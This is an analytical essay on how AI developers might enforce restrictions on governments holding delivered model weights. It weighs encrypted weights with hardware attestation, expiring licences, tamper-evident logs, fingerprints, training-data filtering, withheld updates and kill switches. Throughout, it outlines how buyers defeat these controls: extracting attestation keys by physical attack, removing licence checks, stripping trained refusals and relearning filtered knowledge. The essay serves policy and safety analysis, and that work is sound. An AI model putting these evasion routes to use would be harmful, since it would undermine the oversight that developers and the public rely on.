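Part of Meta's pitch for Llama was that governments could use it outside Meta's control. Kaplan tells them that they can download Llama without sending sensitive data through another AI company, retrain it on their own secrets and run it on devices in the field. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its models off such devices.

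### An alternative to every other supplier

The US government has since treated open-weight models as protection against dependence on companies like Anthropic. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced an arrangement that made Llama easier for every federal agency to adopt. Since the model was already free, GSA mainly checked that it met federal requirements. GSA said open models would help agencies "reduce reliance on closed providers".

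The Pentagon also turned to open models after its break with Anthropic. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Nvidia and Reflection AI, which both publish open models, among eight suppliers approved for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. Emil Michael called open models "a new effort here at the department" and said he wanted "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

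In June 2026 Palantir announced that it would build government systems on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* says that agencies can run the adapted models on air-gapped networks, retrain them on their own data and keep full ownership of the resulting weights. Palantir had brought Claude to the Pentagon under Anthropic's usage policy. With Nemotron, it can offer an agency a model that no developer can withdraw, though the agency may come to depend on Palantir's software instead.

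These open models are weaker than the best closed ones. The leading open models are Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to put those on classified networks. Reflection released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it scored about as well as a Chinese model from July in the company's own tests. The replacements for Claude that Michael praised in September were ChatGPT and Grok, so open models may so far be more of a backup than a first choice.

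Even a mediocre backup weakens the closed developer's bargaining position. In a hypothetical case, the best closed model is worth 100 a year to the Pentagon, an open model already on the network is worth 70, and switching costs 5. Losing the closed model would therefore cost the Pentagon 35. With an 80 per cent chance of being caught and cut off, its expected loss from breaking a restriction is 28, which would not deter a use worth 40. To deter that use, the closed model would have to be worth at least 45 more than the open one, rather than the current 30.

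Earlier, a developer's best protection was for its rivals to adopt the same restriction. Open weights make that much less useful, because even if every AI company banned mass surveillance, none could withdraw the models that governments had already downloaded.

The Pentagon could also use the closed model for permitted work and the open one for the forbidden task. If the task is worth 40 with the closed model and 30 with the open one, breaking the closed developer's restriction gains the Pentagon only 10. That is less than the expected loss of 28, so it would obey. Open models can therefore make a restriction easier to maintain but less useful, since the buyer respects it on the closed model and carries out the surveillance with the open one.

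### Locks for delivered weights

Engineers have proposed several ways for a developer to keep some control over weights it has delivered. In the deterrence condition, some of these raise the chance of detecting a forbidden use (p), others raise the loss the developer can impose (L), and one lowers the value of the use to the buyer (v).

| Measure | Effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on verified hardware | Raises L, and p if the approved software keeps logs | The buyer can't extract the keys from the machine |
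| Expiring licence | Raises L | The buyer can't remove the check or reset the clock |
| Licence enforced by the chip | Raises L | Chipmakers build it in and buyers accept it |
| Tamper-evident log | Raises p | All use passes through the log, and someone reads it |
| Fingerprint | Raises p, mainly for leaked copies | The developer can question the suspect model |
| Capability left out in training | Lowers v | The buyer can't cheaply teach it to the model |
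| Withheld updates | Raises L slowly | The buyer has no equally good alternative |

Trained refusals are not in the table because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of research by the nonprofit AI lab and its partners, describes such safeguards as plausible only where people reach a model through channels the developer monitors. The holder can also add refusals. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes using only a small amount of computing power to retrain Nemotron to decline more harmful requests.

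A developer can ship encrypted weights and withhold the key until the buyer's machine sends a signed report on its hardware and software. The processor signs the report using a secret built in at the factory. If the report shows approved software running on a genuine chip, the machine receives the key and decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory. A machine from which the buyer had removed the logging software would fail the check. On an air-gapped network, a courier could carry the report out and the key in.

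Parts of this are commercially available. Nvidia has offered the necessary protection on its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, and cloud companies rent out machines that use it. But the protection is mainly designed to keep a customer's data safe from the company hosting it. Here the developer wants protection from the customer, who may own the machine and can open it up.

In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that needs physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The keys they obtained let them forge the signed reports, including those that protect AI work on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, don't promise protection against such physical attacks. An intelligence agency could probably do at least as well as these researchers. The US law against breaking digital locks also exempts lawfully authorised intelligence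 work.

The lock would still stop a single office from quietly misusing the model, because the office would need specialists and access to the server room. It is also stronger if a cloud company runs the machines, since the buyer would need that company's help to open them.

**Expiring licences.** A developer can supply a model with software that checks for a signed, dated certificate and stops the model when the certificate expires. Sellers of business software have used such certificates for decades. The developer can deliver a new certificate to an air-gapped network the same way it delivers an update. Someone who controls the machine can remove the check or turn back the clock, so the method is reliable only on protected hardware.

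The leverage it provides depends on the notice period. In the Anthropic example, the Pentagon loses 10 for each month without a model, needs six months to arrange a replacement, and loses another 15 when it migrates. It values freedom from the bans at 40.

| Months left on the licence when the developer refuses to renew | Months without a model | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 65 |
| 3 | 3 | 45 |
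| 4 | 2 | 35 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 |

The Pentagon would accept the bans if it expected three months' notice, but not if it expected four. A careful buyer would insist on enough notice to replace the supplier, and a developer that agreed would lose its leverage.

Some researchers want chips to require a licence to run. In a design James Petrie proposed in 2024, a chip would run only while it held a valid signed licence for a limited amount of computing, which it could check without an internet connection. Other designs, from 2025, add a sealed case that shows signs of tampering. These designs were mainly for enforcing export controls and international agreements on large AI systems, and in 2025 they were still proposals and early prototypes.

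Such a chip would be harder to defeat than a software check, but it would measure how much computing the buyer did, not its purpose. Sorting targets and translating newspapers involve similar computations. A developer could use the chip to end a licence, but would have to learn about the forbidden use some other way.

### Logs and fingerprints

A tamper-evident log would help with that. Each entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would make all the later codes wrong. An outsider who keeps a copy of the latest code can check months later that nobody has rewritten the log. The code reveals nothing about the prompts, so the operator of a classified system could publish it every day. The method is mature, and web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch fraudulent security certificates.

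But an intact log can still be incomplete. The Navy's licence tracker never counted the plug-in half of Bitmanagement's program, and no code would have revealed that. If someone can copy the weights to another machine, their use on that machine won't be logged. A useful log therefore needs the hardware protection as well.

Someone also has to read the prompts. Pentagon staff sent tens of millions of them in the first five months of GenAI.mil, according to the War Department. If an office sends 200 forbidden prompts among a million, and an inspector reads 5,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one forbidden prompt is about 63 per cent. If the inspector recognises only half of the forbidden prompts, the chance of detecting one falls to 39 per cent. In the original worked example, the chance of detection, p, had to reach 0.4 for the restriction to hold on an air-gapped network. A modest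 sample could therefore bring detection close to what the developer needs, provided that L is still 100 and forbidden prompts are reasonably recognisable.

Fingerprinting has a narrower use, which is to identify where a model came from. The developer trains the model to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. If another product gives the same answers, it was probably built from the same weights. The developer can also give each customer a slightly different version, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it.

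In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues put more than 24,000 fingerprints into a small Llama model without making it noticeably worse, and many survived ordinary retraining. Later that year Nasery and other colleagues defeated ten recent fingerprinting methods. Even with a perfect fingerprint, a developer could prove only that an army had its model, not what the army did with it. This would have added little to Meta's case, because ChatBIT's makers had said they used Llama.

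### Leaving a capability out

A developer can also try to make a model incapable of the forbidden use. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They removed documents on the subject from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. Another used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. The full filtering process added less than 1 per cent to the computation required.

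The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments). The best earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, withstood less than a tenth as much.

Other teams have reported larger effects, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models it was equivalent to making training on medicine 7,000 times less efficient. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model then needed over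 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering itself caused the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. They argue that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning. If they are right, a filtered model still lacks the removed information when the buyer receives it, but the developer can't be sure how long that will last.

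A government has a better chance than most of undoing the filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* test retrained models on 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the amount used in their original training, so it shows resistance only to a modest effort. Intelligence agencies have large collections of text on the subjects a developer might leave out. They may not need to retrain the model, because *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. No defense tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents.

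Leaving capabilities out also suits Anthropic's two bans poorly. Dangerous virology is knowledge that a developer can find and delete. Mass surveillance of Americans relies on reading records, matching names and summarising the results, which an honest auditor also has to do. A model without those abilities would be useless to most of the buyer's staff. The method is therefore more promising for keeping weapons knowledge from the public than for restricting a ministry's use of a general-purpose model.

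### How quickly a frozen model loses value

A developer that builds no technical limits into a model can still refuse to send new versions. The federal appeals court in Washington thought the buyer's reliance on updates gave Anthropic lasting influence, because a model without them would be "trapped in amber". The extent of that influence depends on how fast the old copy becomes outdated.

A model already handed over falls behind other companies' newest models within months, or even weeks. Forlini reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released one open model in July 2026 and its successor in August. Vincent reports that Michael told reporters the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". Michael worried that a military tied to one supplier could end up with a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier".

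The copy keeps its lead over free models for longer. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. Beam's results suggest that the best new American open model was about three months behind its Chinese competitors. Together, these figures imply that the best American open model would catch up with a leading closed model roughly nine to fifteen months after the closed model stopped receiving updates. The estimate is rough because the first figure is old and the second comes from one company's tests of its own product.

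A model can remain useful after newer models overtake it. One that summarises maintenance records well in January will do it just as well in December. A model loses value fastest in contests, such as defending a network against attackers who have newer models. A ministry that mostly wants help with paperwork could tolerate a copy without updates for years.

Suppose the developer withholds updates and, on the scale used above, the Pentagon's frozen copy falls behind an up-to-date model by 0.5 in the first month, 1 in the second and so on. Over the six months needed to arrange a replacement, the Pentagon loses 10.5. Migrating adds 15, for a total of 25.5, well below the 40 it gains by escaping the bans. Withholding updates would give the developer enough leverage only if finding a replacement took at least ten months, or if the gap grew more than twice as fast.

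Faster progress therefore helps a developer only while the buyer has no other supplier. Once a rival's models are on the same network, the buyer can get updates from the rival instead. An agency that can retrain an open model can also make some improvements itself, though probably not enough to match a new generation of models.

Unlike the locks, withholding updates leaves the copy already in use unchanged, so no operation fails because of it. The threat is also easier to carry out, since a company can decline to deliver next year's model without putting anyone in immediate danger. The company could ask for evidence of compliance before each release, which would also raise p a little.

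### The kill-switch objection

A measure strong enough to enforce a restriction can also stop a lawful operation. The developer might misread a log, its certificate might expire while a unit is under fire, or an enemy might steal the signing key. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. A military buyer also fears that the developer will use the switch deliberately during a dispute over money or politics, and Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows that this fear is reasonable.

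Governments have the same worry about weapons they buy from each other. In March 2025, when European politicians asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries, the Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. But the buyers depended on American software updates and spare parts. Many had accepted that dependence for years, which suggests that buyers tolerate slow, familiar leverage more readily than a supplier's power to disable a product suddenly.

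A developer could respond by disclosing the switch when the parties sign the contract. The buyer could then plan around it, which Ukraine could not do in 2022. Disclosure also makes it harder for officials to claim later that the company had hidden a threat in its product. But a product with the switch is still just as dangerous to depend on, and a buyer that learns of it while several suppliers are competing will probably choose a supplier whose product has no switch. After Hegseth's memo of January 2026, the Pentagon would almost certainly have made that choice.

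The parties could instead share control of the keys with a neutral custodian. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any two of three holders can use it. If the developer, the buyer and the custodian each held a part, the buyer would need one of the others to keep running the model, and the developer could not stop it alone. The custodian would decide disputes. Businesses already use a similar arrangement to protect buyers, in which software companies deposit their source code with a custodian, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

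It would be difficult to find a custodian that can stand up to a government. A private firm in the United States would face much the same pressure that Anthropic did, and the Pentagon would not trust a foreign firm with a military system. The custodian might also need to decide within hours. A sensible contract would keep the model running until the custodian ruled, perhaps for 30 days. That would protect troops, but it would also give the buyer a month to finish whatever it was doing. The custodian might also demand a share of the deal, like the skipper in Hart and Moore's yacht example.

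Degrading the service is less drastic than stopping it. The developer could slow the model down, withhold its newest features or limit it to a list of agreed tasks. If this took away half of the model's value for six months, the Pentagon would lose 30, plus 15 for migrating. That total of 45 exceeds the 40 it gains from escaping the bans. If the model lost only 30 per cent of its value, the Pentagon would lose only 33 in total. Developers might be more willing to degrade a service than to stop it, since this is less likely to get someone killed. But it can still disrupt military operations. When Ukraine's drones were subject to speed limits in October 2026, they still had a slow connection, but troops had to cancel missions.

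The mildest proposal omits the switch and has an inspector general review the logs. The Pentagon's inspector general already employs people with security clearances and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The developer would never see the prompts, but it would receive a yearly statement on whether the department had kept to the restrictions, and could refuse to supply the next model without that statement. This addresses the objection about secrecy and most of the objection about interference, and it would probably work well against a single office that misused a model without permission.

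Checks by an inspector general would work much less well against the department's leadership. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. An inspector who can be dismissed this way may hesitate to report a programme that the secretary has approved. The inspector would also need authority to check compliance with both the contract term and the law. The department would have to agree to that before it depended on the developer's model, or while it still had reason to want the next one.
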